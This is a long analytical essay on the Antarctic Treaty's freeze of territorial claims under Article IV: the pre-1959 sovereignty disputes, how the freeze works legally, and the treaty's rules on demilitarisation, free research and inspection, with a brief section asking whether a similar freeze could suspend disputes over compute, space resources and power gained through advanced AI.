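# The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims and whether it could suspend disputes over compute, resources and power from advanced AI

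## The Antarctic dispute before 1959 and the question it raises for AI

Antarctica is the only continent without a native population, and no state holds any part of it as undisputed territory. Seven states claim sectors of it. On 1 December 1959 those seven and five others signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington, and since 23 June 1961 the treaty has governed the land and ice shelves south of 60° South. It reserves the region for peaceful purposes and leaves scientists free to work anywhere in it. Article IV leaves the question of ownership unsettled. The parties keep their claims and their objections to other states' claims, and nothing anyone does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken either.

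This is usually called a freeze of claims, an agreement that claims stay as they were on a fixed date and that no later act adds to or subtracts from them. *Frozen Empires* (Howkins, 2008) notes that diplomats were already making the pun at the time. The freeze has lasted more than sixty years, which makes it a natural model for suspending other disputes, including those that advanced AI could set off. Judging the model requires knowing what kind of dispute it suspended and why more ordinary remedies had failed.

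### What it takes to own empty land

Sovereignty over a territory is the right to govern it and to keep other states from doing so. Title is the legal ground on which a state holds that right, such as a treaty in which a former owner ceded the land. Where land has no owner, the traditional ground is discovery followed by effective occupation, which means that the state settles the place or at least runs it by licensing, taxing and policing the people who come there. This rule was hard to apply to Antarctica because nobody could settle it in the ordinary sense, and governments disagreed about how much activity counted as occupation.

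In April 1924, as the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen was about to set out for the Arctic, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes wrote to Norway's envoy that a discoverer could not establish sovereignty in the polar regions by taking possession. In May he gave an American citizen the same answer about Antarctica, writing that discovery gave no valid claim "unless the discovery is followed by an actual settlement of the discovered countries". By this test, no country owned any part of Antarctica or was likely to. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) treats these letters as the foundation of American policy ever since.

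The British government set a much lower standard for a valid claim. It had regulated and taxed whaling in the region since 1906, and it pointed out that Norwegian, Argentine and Chilean companies had applied for its licences. In the late 1940s, in notes reprinted as *Antarctic claims*, the Foreign Office based Britain's title on "innumerable acts of occupation and administration". Argentina and Chile replied that the Antarctic Peninsula lies directly south of South America and that they had inherited whatever Spain had owned there. They also built bases in case a court applied the British test.

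Under a rule of this kind, a state's activity in a territory can serve as evidence for its claim. In January 1934 the British ambassador in Washington complained to the State Department about two American expeditions, led by Richard Byrd and Lincoln Ellsworth. He objected, among other things, to a US post office and US postage stamps, which he said infringed British sovereignty and New Zealand's administrative rights. If a stamp could count as evidence, so could a hut or a weather station, and a state that did nothing risked ending up with a weaker claim than a more active rival.

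### Seven claims and two reservations

Muntean dates the earliest claims, Chile's own government cited its decree of 1940, and Howkins places Argentina's claim during the Second World War.

| Claimant | Date of claim | Sector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 1908, redrawn 1917 | 20° W to 80° W |
| New Zealand | 1923 | 160° E to 150° W |
| France | 1924 | 136° E to 142° E |
| Australia | 1933 | 45° E to 160° E, apart from the French strip |
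| Norway | 1939 | 20° W to 45° E |
| Chile | 1940 | 53° W to 90° W |
| Argentina | Second World War | 25° W to 74° W |

Most of these sectors do not overlap, and the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, France and Norway recognise one another's. On the Peninsula, however, the British sector covers the whole of the Argentine one and all but the westernmost ten degrees of the Chilean one. Hayton (1960) notes in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* that formal claims conflict nowhere else on the continent. The 1908 decree setting out the British claim also accidentally included part of southern Patagonia, an error officials had to correct in 1917.

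No state has claimed the sector between 90° W and 150° W, which includes Marie Byrd Land. Nobody had landed on its coast until 1960. Hayton thought the claimants would have been pleased to see the United States take it, because an American claim would have tacitly endorsed dividing the continent into sectors.

The United States never made a claim. It recognised no other state's claim, on Hughes's ground, but from 1934 it also reserved, somewhat inconsistently, whatever rights its own citizens' exploration might have given it. In the later treaty's terms this is a basis of claim, meaning past acts on which a state that has made no claim could found one later. Private ambition was partly behind the reservation. In 1936 Congress approved a gold medal for Ellsworth for claiming some 350,000 square miles on the country's behalf, a claim that the government never adopted. Two years later Cordell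 Hull, then Secretary of State, advised Ellsworth that he might suitably claim any land he newly explored, even inside another state's sector, but would not put the advice in writing. Muntean counts the policy of 1924 as unbroken for a century, and formally it was. For two decades, though, American officials quietly collected evidence of a kind that was worthless under their own doctrine, in case the doctrine did not prevail.

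The Soviet Union had whaling fleets in southern waters from the late 1940s, and Russia, like the United States and Britain, says one of its own sailors saw the continent first. In June 1950 the Soviet government demanded a part in any international talks on the region and said it would not recognise an arrangement reached without it. It too made no claim but kept the option of making one.

### From protest notes to marines

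In the southern summers of 1946–47 and 1947–48, Argentina and Chile each sent naval expeditions into the sector Britain claimed. On 17 February 1948 Chile's president, Gabriel González Videla, became the first head of state to visit Antarctica and declared the Antarctic Peninsula an integral part of Chile. Each government built bases partly because the others did. Chile's defence minister complained that spring that two bases had already cost over ten million pesos and that more would only provoke Argentina and Britain, which could afford to build more than Chile.

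On 30 November 1948, Britain, Argentina and Chile issued matching statements that they foresaw no need to send warships south of 60° South that season, apart from "routine movements such as have been customary for a number of years". They renewed this standstill, meaning an agreement to stop or cap an activity, every year until 1959. It was weak, since all three kept sending "customary" ships. Chile also wanted it to cover new bases. According to a US State Department telegram (1948), the British refused because agreeing to leave the existing Argentine and Chilean bases alone might look like admitting that they were legal. Because a cap on activity could become evidence about title, a standstill needs a without-prejudice clause to be safe to sign. Under such a clause, neither the agreement nor acts under it can serve as evidence for or against anyone's legal position.

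On 1 February 1952, a British party landed at Hope Bay, at the tip of the Peninsula, to rebuild a base that had burned down. Argentines already there fired machine-gun bursts over their heads and forced them back to their ship at gunpoint. The Argentine government apologised, saying an officer had taken his orders too literally, and the British built their hut next to the Argentine one, protected by a frigate. Juan Perón, Argentina's president, gave the Argentine sailors a hero's welcome when they returned.

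A year later, in February 1953, marines from HMS Snipe landed on Deception Island, which has the best natural harbour in the region. They demolished two huts that Argentina and Chile had put up beside a British airfield and arrested the two Argentines they found. The men were soldiers in uniform, but they were charged with trespass under civilian law. The US embassy in Buenos Aires remarked that military law would have been enough. But trespass is an offence against an owner, so by bringing that charge Britain was asserting title to the land.

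Chile's foreign minister told the American ambassador that his country must restore its hut "even if it costs us our whole fleet", and threatened to invoke the Rio Treaty, the mutual-defence pact of the American states. The minister lost his post on 1 April 1953, for reasons that went beyond the island, and his president chose not to fight. It is hard to say how close the three countries came to war. US officials had described the quarrel in 1948 as almost entirely a matter of prestige, but they also warned that lesser disputes had started wars.

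### Why the settlements failed

The American government did not want to choose between Britain and its own Latin American allies, so in August 1948 it first proposed placing Antarctica under a United Nations trusteeship, the arrangement under which states administered former colonies on the UN's behalf. American officials conceded that the system was meant "for the development of peoples, not penguins", but found nothing in the UN Charter to forbid it. Of the seven claimants, only New Zealand was enthusiastic. The British feared that UN involvement would let the Soviet bloc in, and Argentina and Chile refused to give up what they called national territory.

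The State Department then suggested a condominium, in which the seven claimants and the United States would merge their rights into one sovereignty and hold it jointly. Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, publicly welcomed the American initiative (Hansard, 1948), and New Zealand favoured it, but the other five claimants did not. In its reply, sent to Washington in the telegram *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State* (1948), Chile cited Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago that became Norwegian after plans for shared rule failed. Chile's foreign minister added that no Chilean government could abandon the claim without a serious collision with public opinion. Years of patriotic campaigning in Chile and Argentina had limited what either government could sign. *Antarctica* (Boggs, 1957) shows that the State Department was still drafting studies of both schemes in 1957.

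In January 1955 the British government turned to its remaining option, litigation, and invited Argentina and Chile to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. When they declined, it filed a case against each that May. The Court can bind only states that accept its jurisdiction. Argentina and Chile both refused to accept it, so the Court struck the cases from its list in March 1956.

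Conservative ministers in London could present a defeat in court as respect for law, but they could not present a retreat that way. The British were also falling behind. Argentina had just bought an icebreaker and opened the southernmost base on the continent, and British officials told the Americans that they wanted the application to impose a cut-off on Argentine advances. Lawyers call such a cut-off a critical date, after which a court ignores the parties' conduct when it decides who holds title. Perón thought he was winning on the ground and saw no reason to let a judge divide the territory. Chilean officials believed in their historical case but feared losing in court because they knew they had occupied less than their rivals.

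Trusteeship or condominium would have required every claimant to give something up, and a court judgment would have meant a public defeat for at least one of them. An unresolved dispute was better for Argentina and Chile than either outcome.

### The idea of not counting

Chile, which was losing the race for bases, proposed a way round this. Julio Escudero, a Chilean professor of international law, had helped to draw up his country's claim in 1940 and had long advised against competing to build bases. In July 1948 he gave Caspar Green, a visiting State Department official, a plan under which the interested states would freeze their legal rights and interests for five or ten years (notes to a memorandum by Hulley, 1949). In October Chile's government officially proposed the plan in the same note that rejected the American scheme. States would exchange scientific data and declare that new bases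 and expeditions south of 60° could not strengthen anyone's claim. The agreement would last five or more years, giving them time to work out a final solution.

Under Escudero's plan, countries could still have built in Antarctica, but what they built would not have strengthened their territorial claims. Such a rule removes much of the reason to race, and no government has to tell its voters that it has given anything away. The Americans objected at the time that the formula would only prolong the problem. That was true, but the Chileans saw the delay as the plan's merit, because they wanted to leave the settlement until the world crisis had passed.

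By late 1949 the State Department had come to support the plan. *Antarctica* (Hulley, 1950) describes the department's intention to give the Chileans a revised draft, which dropped whaling because a separate convention already covered it and provided for a joint scientific committee. The Americans meant to leave the Soviet Union out. The plan then stalled, partly because the Chileans delayed, looking for the best moment to launch it. The Soviet demand of June 1950 also made an exclusive arrangement look less useful. Above all, the plan suited a state that was behind in building bases, but it needed the agreement of Argentina, which was ahead. Perón was expanding his bases and had little interest in a deal that would make them legally worthless.

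It came back through the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and had Antarctica as one of its main areas of study. The programme was also political. When the American scientist Lloyd Berkner proposed it, he was also writing a paper on science and foreign relations for the State Department, and an admiral on the National Security Council wanted the United States to delay any claim until the research showed what resources were there. At the planning meeting in Paris in July 1955, the Soviet delegates announced that they would build a base at the South Pole. When they learned that the Americans had already chosen that site, they immediately switched to the point farthest from any ocean.

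Argentina and Chile feared that all this research would weaken their claims, so in Paris they moved that it should have no bearing on sovereignty. The French chairman, Georges Laclavère, at first refused the motion, arguing that even a denial of political meaning would bring politics into a scientific body. The two delegations insisted, and the other Western delegates had begun to worry that the Soviet Union would use its stations as the basis for a claim, so an informal "Gentleman's Agreement" went through. It had an end date, and Hayton notes that it lapsed with the programme, so that from 1 January 1959 anything a state did in Antarctica again counted fully toward a claim.

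### Sixty meetings and a treaty

By then negotiations for a firmer arrangement were under way. In 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower gave up the idea of an American claim and decided to seek a treaty for peaceful use, free access and joint administration. He included the Soviet Union despite the doubts of his military chiefs. Soviet scientists were already in Antarctica, and the argument that prevailed was that "Failure to invite them would not cause them to leave." On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the eleven other states that had worked in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year: the seven claimants, plus Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union.

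Their representatives met sixty times in private before the formal conference opened on 15 October 1959, but they still had no agreed draft. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State when the talks began, had expected most trouble from Argentina and Chile. He had wondered whether the tip of the Peninsula might have to stay outside the joint arrangements, but it was included. The United States, Britain and others pressed for compulsory jurisdiction by a court, which the Soviet Union and the Latin American states refused. An Argentine proposal to ban all nuclear explosions held up agreement until the last day, when the Americans gave way. Poland asked for a seat, with Soviet support, but did not get one.

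The central bargain came from Escudero's draft. The claimants kept their claims, the United States and the Soviet Union still refused to recognise those claims while keeping their own bases of claim, and the remaining states kept their objections. Unlike his draft, the treaty had no expiry date and included the Soviet Union. The US Senate approved it by 66 votes to 21 in 1960, after complaints that the Soviets were untrustworthy and that the United States should have claimed part of Antarctica for itself.

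Muntean gives two reasons why an idea that had failed in 1950 succeeded in 1959: the Geophysical Year had proved that rivals could work side by side, and the United States had adopted the Chilean formula instead of asking for renunciation. Howkins gives less credit to the goodwill of scientists and argues that the research mattered because it convinced British officials that the Peninsula was not worth the cost of holding it exclusively. Whaling was in decline and hopes of mineral wealth had faded, so Britain could exchange formal ownership for influence within a small group of countries. Perón's fall in 1955 probably helped, and so did the arrival of two superpowers that could outbuild everyone else. These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for other disputes. If habits of cooperation made the difference, other rivals could cultivate them, but if it was the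 continent's low value, the method may fail where more is at stake.

### From ice to advanced AI

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and compresses many years of technical progress into a few. If they are right, governments and companies could, within a few years, gain control of things that no existing rule allocates, before anyone knew what those things were worth or who would end up ahead. Negotiating a full agreement on who should own what would probably take longer than the technology allowed. Meanwhile, every early move might later count as a reason to keep what it had won, as a hut did on Deception Island. Postponing the decision could reduce the reward for haste and leave the final settlement, the later agreement that decides the claims a freeze left open, to people who know more. But the actor in front, like Perón, has the least reason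 to agree to a postponement.

One might try to suspend three kinds of claim in this way: claims to unowned resources, such as those in space; claims to compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems; and claims to political or economic power gained through AI. Space looks most like Antarctica, since it too is territory without an owner. Compute already has owners, who can use it whether or not anyone recognises their title. Power gained through AI may not take the form of a legal claim. Few published proposals apply Article IV to any of these, so any comparison has to start from how the article works.

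## How Article IV keeps every position intact

Article IV is about 160 words long in *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), the official British printing by Her Majesty's Stationery Office. The article's first paragraph limits how anyone may interpret the treaty, and its second limits what a state can gain from its conduct in Antarctica while the treaty lasts.

### Three limbs for three groups of states

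Paragraph 1 rules out three readings of the treaty, and the drafters wrote each exclusion with a different group of states in mind.

Limb (a) protects the seven claimants by barring anyone from interpreting the treaty as a renunciation of "previously asserted rights of or claims to territorial sovereignty". They needed this assurance because, by signing, they let scientists from every other party work in their sectors without permission, accepted foreign inspectors and gave up the right to build military bases there. Without limb (a), a later court might have taken these concessions as a sign that a claimant no longer regarded the land as its own.

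Limb (b) protects any basis of claim, and it is there for the United States and the Soviet Union, whose position Russia has inherited. Under it, the treaty is not a "renunciation or diminution" of such a basis, whether the basis comes from a government's own activities, "those of its nationals" or some other source. The reference to nationals suited the United States, since much of its evidence came from private explorers such as Ellsworth. The limb also refers only to a basis that a party "may have", so a government that thought American exploration had created no rights could sign without contradicting itself.

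Limb (a) does not mention "diminution", so on a very strict reading the treaty could weaken a claim without ending it. This probably does no harm, because limb (b) rules out diminution of any party's basis of claim, and the discoveries and licences behind a British or Australian claim are such bases.

Limb (c) protects each state's decision to recognise or not to recognise any other state's claim or basis of claim. It matters most to states that reject all the claims. The National Academies count five of these among the original signatories: Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. Such a state might fear that signing a treaty with Australia covering land Australia claims would look like accepting that claim. Claimants use limb (c) too. Britain can continue to recognise Australia's claim and reject Argentina's, and Chile need not accept that the United States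 or Russia has any basis for a claim.

The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) accurately describes all these positions as "explicitly protected", but paragraph 1 protects them only from the treaty. It is a without-prejudice clause, which the 1948 naval standstill lacked. If the article had stopped there, every new hut would still have counted as evidence for a claim, and states would have kept racing to build them.

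### Two rules about conduct

The first sentence of paragraph 2 removes the legal reward for racing to occupy territory. No act or activity that takes place while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying a claim" or create rights of sovereignty. "Asserting" covers a state that wants to make a claim, and "supporting" covers one that wants to strengthen the claim it has. "Denying" protects a claimant that does very little, because a rival cannot use its own busy station as evidence that the claimant is not in charge. For a state in Chile's position, with fewer bases than its neighbours, this may have been the most valuable word in the article. The ban on creating rights also rules out prescription, the doctrine that long, open and unchallenged possession can cure a defective title.

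The next sentence forbids states to assert new claims or enlarge old ones. A state may still build as many stations as it likes, but doing so neither creates nor strengthens a claim.

The standstill is needed even though new conduct cannot support a claim, because a state could base a new claim on what it did before the treaty. American expeditions had explored Marie Byrd Land for decades by then, and limb (b) preserves whatever rights they created. Without the standstill, the United States could have annexed the sector the day after the treaty took effect, relying entirely on old evidence. The standstill prevents the United States from turning its basis of claim into a claim while the treaty lasts.

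### An agreed critical date

Judges have long used a similar device, the critical date. The best-known example is the Island of Palmas case of 1928, in which the United States and the Netherlands disputed a small island south of the Philippines. The American claim came from Spain, which had ceded the Philippines in a treaty of 10 December 1898. Spain could pass on only what it owned, so the arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, had to decide who held the island on that day. Nothing either government did later could change the answer. Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands because the Dutch had exercised authority there over a long period, while Spain had little to show beyond discovery.

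Courts apply the rule with some flexibility. Huber was willing to use later events to shed light on earlier ones. In 2002, in a dispute between Indonesia and Malaysia over the islands of Ligitan and Sipadan, the International Court of Justice accepted that later acts may count if they are a normal continuation of earlier ones and the state did not intend them to improve its legal position.

Article IV stops acts done while the treaty is "in force" from counting towards a claim, so the critical date is the day the treaty took effect, not the day it was signed. According to the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), that was 23 June 1961, when Argentina, Australia and Chile deposited the last ratifications. The scientists' Gentleman's Agreement had lapsed at the end of 1958, so on the wording of Article IV, a new base set up during the nearly thirty months in between still counted towards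 a claim.

The agreed date is stricter than a judicial one in that Article IV has no exception for the normal continuation of earlier activity. Argentina has kept people on the South Orkney Islands, just inside the treaty area, since 1904. A court using the ordinary test might well accept that whole record, but between the treaty's parties, Argentina can rely on it only up to June 1961.

In another respect, the agreed date is weaker than a court's critical date. A court excludes later conduct permanently because it goes on to decide who owns the land. Article IV leaves ownership undecided and excludes later conduct only while the treaty is in force. If the treaty ended, anything states did after that would count again.

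### A station that stays for forty years

Suppose that in 1995 a state with no claim or basis of claim builds a station in the Australian sector. It keeps people there every winter, runs a post office, and applies its own law to all its staff. In 2035 the treaty ends because enough parties have left. This would take an unusual event, since the treaty "runs indefinitely", according to *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 US Office of Technology Assessment study of a proposed minerals treaty. Australia and the newcomer now both want the land around the station.

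On ordinary empty land, the newcomer would have a strong case. It has occupied the place continuously for forty years and governed everyone there, while Australia has neither taxed nor policed them. Article IV rules out this argument, because the newcomer cannot use its presence either to support its own claim or to deny Australia's. A lawyer might instead rely on Australia's failure to act, since a failure is not literally an "act" or an "activity". That would probably not work either, because Australia's inaction matters only if there was a rival it should have resisted, and the article excludes the rival's activity.

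The newcomer can still argue that Australia never had good title, because it claimed a vast area in 1933 based on a few voyages and landings, nobody had settled the area by 1961, and most states never accepted the claim. Joining the treaty has not weakened this objection.

The same limits apply to Australia's side of the case. It can rely on the 1933 claim and on what British and Australian expeditions did before June 1961. It can explain that it tolerated the station because the treaty obliged it to allow scientific work, and that tolerating it was not an admission. It cannot cite the stations it has run, the maps it has printed or the laws it has passed since 1961. It also cannot argue that the newcomer acknowledged Australian authority by notifying Australia of its expeditions, because the treaty required every party to give that notice.

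A judge in 2035 would therefore have to decide the case on evidence from 1961 or earlier. If the newcomer were the United States, there would be a little more evidence. It could include the 1840 voyage of Charles Wilkes, the American naval officer who charted part of this coast, although the voyage would fail Secretary Hughes's 1924 test.

But the newcomer still has one advantage, its physical head start, even though it gets no legal credit for the forty years. The ban on new claims ends with the treaty, so the newcomer can claim territory immediately, and it already has the buildings, fuel and trained people it needs to start occupying the land in earnest. A state with nothing nearby might need years to catch up.

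### What the article leaves undone

The freeze differs from the settlements that the claimants had turned down. Limb (a) expressly provides that the treaty is not a renunciation of any claim, and Australia still claims 42 per cent of the continent. A claimant may drop its claim, but the treaty does not require it to.

The parties also did not create joint ownership like the condominium the State Department had proposed in 1948. Britain acquired no share in Norway's sector or in Marie Byrd Land, and the parties have no collective title they could sell or divide. The treaty gives each party only the freedoms and duties in its other articles.

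Article IV leaves open whether anyone owns Antarctica, and the most common mistake is to read it as a ruling that nobody does. Szpak (2025), in *Antarctica and U.S. Policy*, states that in international law the continent is an area beyond national jurisdiction. Most governments would agree, but this is the non-claimants' position, and limb (a) equally preserves the opposite view. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does contain a ruling of that kind, under which no state can appropriate the Moon or other celestial bodies. Seven of the Antarctic Treaty's twelve original signatories claimed territory there and would not have signed a similar ruling.

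The parties froze the strength of each claim and the process of settling it. They did not suspend the claims themselves, which claimants still hold, print on maps and teach in schools.

### Where the wording runs out

Article IV is clear about huts and expeditions but much less clear about four other matters, all of which lawyers have argued over.

One unsettled question is what counts as enlarging a claim, which Article IV forbids. Moving a boundary on the ice would clearly count, but cases at sea are harder. The exclusive economic zone, a belt up to 200 nautical miles wide in which a coastal state controls fishing and minerals, did not yet exist in law when the treaty was signed in 1959. Australia has since declared such a zone off its Antarctic sector. Australia's defenders say the zone comes automatically with the coast, so the country has claimed no territory beyond what it claimed in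 1933. Critics answer that Australia now asserts control over a huge area of water that it did not control when the treaty took effect in 1961, and that this is an enlargement in the ordinary sense of the word.

The text supports both sides. The ban covers claims to "territorial sovereignty", while an exclusive economic zone gives a state only rights over resources. But under the preceding sentence, no act can create "any rights of sovereignty". A tribunal could hardly choose between these arguments without first deciding whether Australia owns the coast, which the article leaves open. The same difficulty arose with the seabed when coastal states had to file its outer limits with a United Nations commission.

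Claimants also continue to legislate for their sectors, though whether they may do so is open to question. *Does Space Law Prevent Patterns of Antarctic Imperialism in Outer Space?* (Padden, 2022) gives examples of such official acts. Argentina and Chile require by law that every map of the country include its Antarctic sector. Britain applies the law of England and Wales to marriages in its sector, and in 2012 it named part of the sector Queen Elizabeth Land. Some governments have insisted on stamping the passports of people who visit the part of the continent they claim. In 1978 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to Antarctica so that her child would be born there.

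None of this breaks Article IV, because the first rule of paragraph 2 only makes conduct worthless as evidence. A claimant may therefore pass a statute for its sector or build a hut there. Enforcing the statute against foreigners is riskier. In 1999 Australia's parliament made it an offence to kill whales in a sanctuary that included the waters off its Antarctic sector, and the act applied to foreign ships too. The animal-welfare group Humane Society International took a Japanese whaling company to court over the killing of more than 400 minke whales. In 2008 the Federal Court of Australia declared the hunt illegal and ordered the company to stop, but the Australian government did not enforce the order. Japan had never recognised the Australian claim, and seizing a Japanese ship would have forced both governments to defend their positions on ownership in public, perhaps before an international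 tribunal.

Most claimants avoid the problem by applying their Antarctic laws only to their own nationals. But Szpak, citing the legal scholar Shirley Scott, notes that Australia has recently asserted jurisdiction over its sector on a general territorial basis. If other claimants did the same and enforced it, the rule that such acts cannot support a claim would do little to help the foreigners they arrested.

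A treaty binds only its parties, so a state that has never joined could claim Marie Byrd Land without breaking Article IV, and its activities there would count towards its title in the ordinary way. The parties have promised only to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, to see that no one acts against the treaty's principles. They would presumably refuse to recognise the claim and put pressure on the state's government. Some might argue that, after so many years of general acceptance, the freeze has become part of customary law and binds everyone, but that would be hard to prove.

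The exclusion of evidence probably also applies only between parties. Australia cannot cite its post-1961 stations as evidence for its claim against Japan, which is a party, but it could reasonably do so against a state outside the treaty. So far this has mattered little, because the states able to run an Antarctic station have an interest in joining.

The last doubt is whether a court would ignore more than sixty years of conduct. There is good legal reason to think it would, because the parties agreed to the exclusion in advance, in plain words, and courts already disregard conduct after a critical date without anyone's consent. But the length of time makes this awkward. In the Island of Palmas case, Huber held that a state must maintain its title by continuing to exercise authority. A claimant in Antarctica could not rely on anything it had done since the treaty took effect in 1961. Its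 opponents could not use that gap against it, because Article IV also excludes conduct as a basis for denying a claim. The court would have to judge the claims as they stood in 1961, which no tribunal has had to do for a whole continent.

Governments' behaviour suggests that they do not entirely trust the exclusion. In the 1960s, after the treaty took effect, the United States built Palmer Station on the Antarctic Peninsula. The Soviet Union soon followed with a station named after Bellingshausen, the Russian officer who sighted the continent in 1820. Szpak reads both names as reminders to the claimants of how far back the superpowers' own connections went. Such gestures have no legal value between the parties. They are no doubt partly aimed at voters at home, who like to see a minister open a school or a post office on the ice. They also look like insurance, much like the evidence that American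 officials collected before the war.

This insurance may be sensible, because if the claims are ever settled, diplomats will probably negotiate the settlement rather than leave it to a court. They will know which countries have runways in Antarctica, and a rule about evidence does not stop them from taking that into account.

### Does the article only hide the dispute?

Triggs (1985) subtitled *The Antarctic Treaty Regime* "A Workable Compromise or a Purgatory of Ambiguity". The second description is easy to defend. Article IV has not brought Argentina, Britain and Chile any closer to agreement. It does not settle who may license a mine, or whose police may arrest a murderer from a third country. Whenever somebody wants to do something the drafters did not foresee, the parties must work out whether Article IV can be stretched to cover it. And since no claimant has given anything up, any of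 them can fall back on sovereignty when the treaty stops serving its interests.

The parties could sign the article only because each could read it in its own way. When foreign scientists work at a station in the Australian sector, Australia can say that they are on Australian soil with the consent it gave by signing the treaty. The scientists' own government can say that the land belongs to nobody, so Australia's consent is irrelevant. Both governments want the work to go on, and neither has to persuade the other first. A clearer text would have made one of them wrong, and the negotiators had already seen trusteeship, condominium and litigation fail for that reason.

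Only part of Article IV is vague, though much of the argument treats all of it that way. The article deliberately leaves open who owns the land, but it states clearly that no state loses or improves its position. This does not cause disputes, because states can tell what is allowed without knowing who owns the land. The parties do disagree about what they promised each other on enlarging claims and on enforcement, and a state can act on its own reading in a way that others see as a breach. The charge of ambiguity is strong on those points, especially because the sea and its resources have become more valuable since 1959.

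The criticism is weaker on the central question, because critics would have to show that a better agreement was available in 1959, and none seems to have been. It is also not quite right that the article hides the dispute. Every party knows exactly what the others claim, and the text mentions the disagreement three times, but the parties agreed to stop acting on it.

Padden reports a different objection, which does not depend on ambiguity. Critics complain that the article rewarded colonialism by preserving the claims instead of removing them. Claimants answer that the treaty validates none of the claims and that limb (c) lets any new member reject them all. This is true, but it leaves out an imbalance between early and late arrivals. The United States and Russia keep whatever rights they earned before June 1961, while a state that built its first station in the 1980s can earn none as long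 as the treaty lasts, however long it stays.

India raised the question of Antarctica at the United Nations in 1956 out of concern for newly independent states, and gained a vote at treaty meetings in 1983. Padden writes that India's invitation came with pressure to drop its call to decolonise the continent. Malaysia, whose prime minister called the arrangement colonialist in 1982, signed in 2011. Both can now take part in running Antarctica while refusing to recognise anyone's title to it. But neither can acquire the kind of reserved right that Ellsworth's flights may have given the United States.

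## The rules that let states work on land whose ownership is undecided

Under Article IV, what states do in Antarctica does not count as evidence for or against a territorial claim, but the article forbids very little of what they do. With only Article IV in place, Argentine sailors could still have fired over the heads of British landing parties, Britain could still have sent marines to pull down huts, and somebody would probably have died eventually. The other articles therefore regulate conduct, and almost all of them work regardless of who owns the land. A government that wanted to freeze claims to something other than Antarctic land would also need equivalents of these rules.

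### Soldiers but no bases

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". It lists bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples.

Article I of the treaty allows military personnel and equipment to be used for research or any other peaceful purpose. Without that exception much of the work would stop, because navies and air forces run many of the ships and aircraft that can reach the continent. A French navy crew, for example, sails *L'Astrolabe*, the ship that supplies France's coastal station. The legal test is the purpose of the mission, so a warship may deliver fuel to a station but may not land marines to enforce a claim.

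Article V bans nuclear explosions for any purpose and the disposal of radioactive waste, but it does not ban reactors. Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas, so warships can probably still sail through Antarctic waters. In that one respect the treaty is looser than the naval standstill that Britain, Argentina and Chile had renewed each year until 1959.

These bans support the freeze by making breakout harder. Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement to seize what it kept out of reach. A state with garrisons could wait for the treaty to fail and then hold its ground by force, whereas having only scientists and some buildings there would give it a much smaller head start over its rivals.

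### Science without permits

Article II continues the freedom of research that scientists had during the International Geophysical Year. A government can send an expedition into a claimed sector, or build there, without the claimant's permission. China's newest station, Qinling, is on Inexpressible Island, in the sector New Zealand claims, and New Zealand had no power to refuse it.

No international body has to approve a station either. *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the builder only has to meet certain transparency and environmental rules. China has already submitted a draft environmental study for a sixth station.

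Article III also requires states to share research plans, staff and results, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", so each government judges how much it can share. Exchanging staff is useful beyond science because a foreigner who spends a winter at a station sees what goes on there.

### Inspection at any time

Article VII allows each Consultative Party, meaning a state with a vote at treaty meetings, to appoint its own nationals as observers, whose names it must give to the other Consultative Parties. The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". They may enter every station, examine the equipment, board ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and observe any area from the air. A claimant cannot turn them away as trespassers. Every party must also give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any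 military personnel it sends, so inspectors know where to look.

The treaty has no central inspectorate, and governments inspect when they choose to. *New Memorandum Elaborates U.S. Engagement in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, counts more than sixty inspections since the treaty took effect. The United States has carried out sixteen, the most unannounced inspections by any country according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* lists twelve by Australia since 1963. Some remote or new stations have never been visited, and no inspector visited Russia's Molodezhnaya station between 1983 and 2020.

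The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections December 2023* shows what inspectors look at. They may check compliance with any provision of the treaty or its 1991 environmental protocol, but they normally concentrate on peaceful use, open science, care of the environment and the bans on mining, military activity, nuclear explosions and radioactive waste. That December, three Australian observers visited Dumont d'Urville, the main French coastal station, which nobody had inspected since 1995. They found it in full compliance with the treaty, but it did not treat its waste water, although wildlife colonies surround it. It also needed proper procedures for fuel spills and had to clear away old structures and waste. The ship *L'Astrolabe* was carrying a non-native plant. The observers also asked France to enter information it already collected, including on military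 personnel, in the treaty parties' shared electronic system.

This was a friendly inspection. The two countries had agreed to inspect each other that season, and the Australians lived on the French ship they were inspecting. France gave them a completed checklist about its stations before they sailed from Hobart. The two governments exchanged draft reports only after both visits were over, presumably so that neither would soften its findings in return for a favourable report.

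After a visit, the inspecting state sends its draft report to the inspected state for comment and then circulates the report to all parties. The parties consider it at their annual meeting, and anyone can read it. No compulsory action follows, and an essay in IPS Journal points out that the treaty established no sanctions. A bad finding leads to a recommendation and some embarrassment, and other governments may pursue the matter through diplomacy if they care enough.

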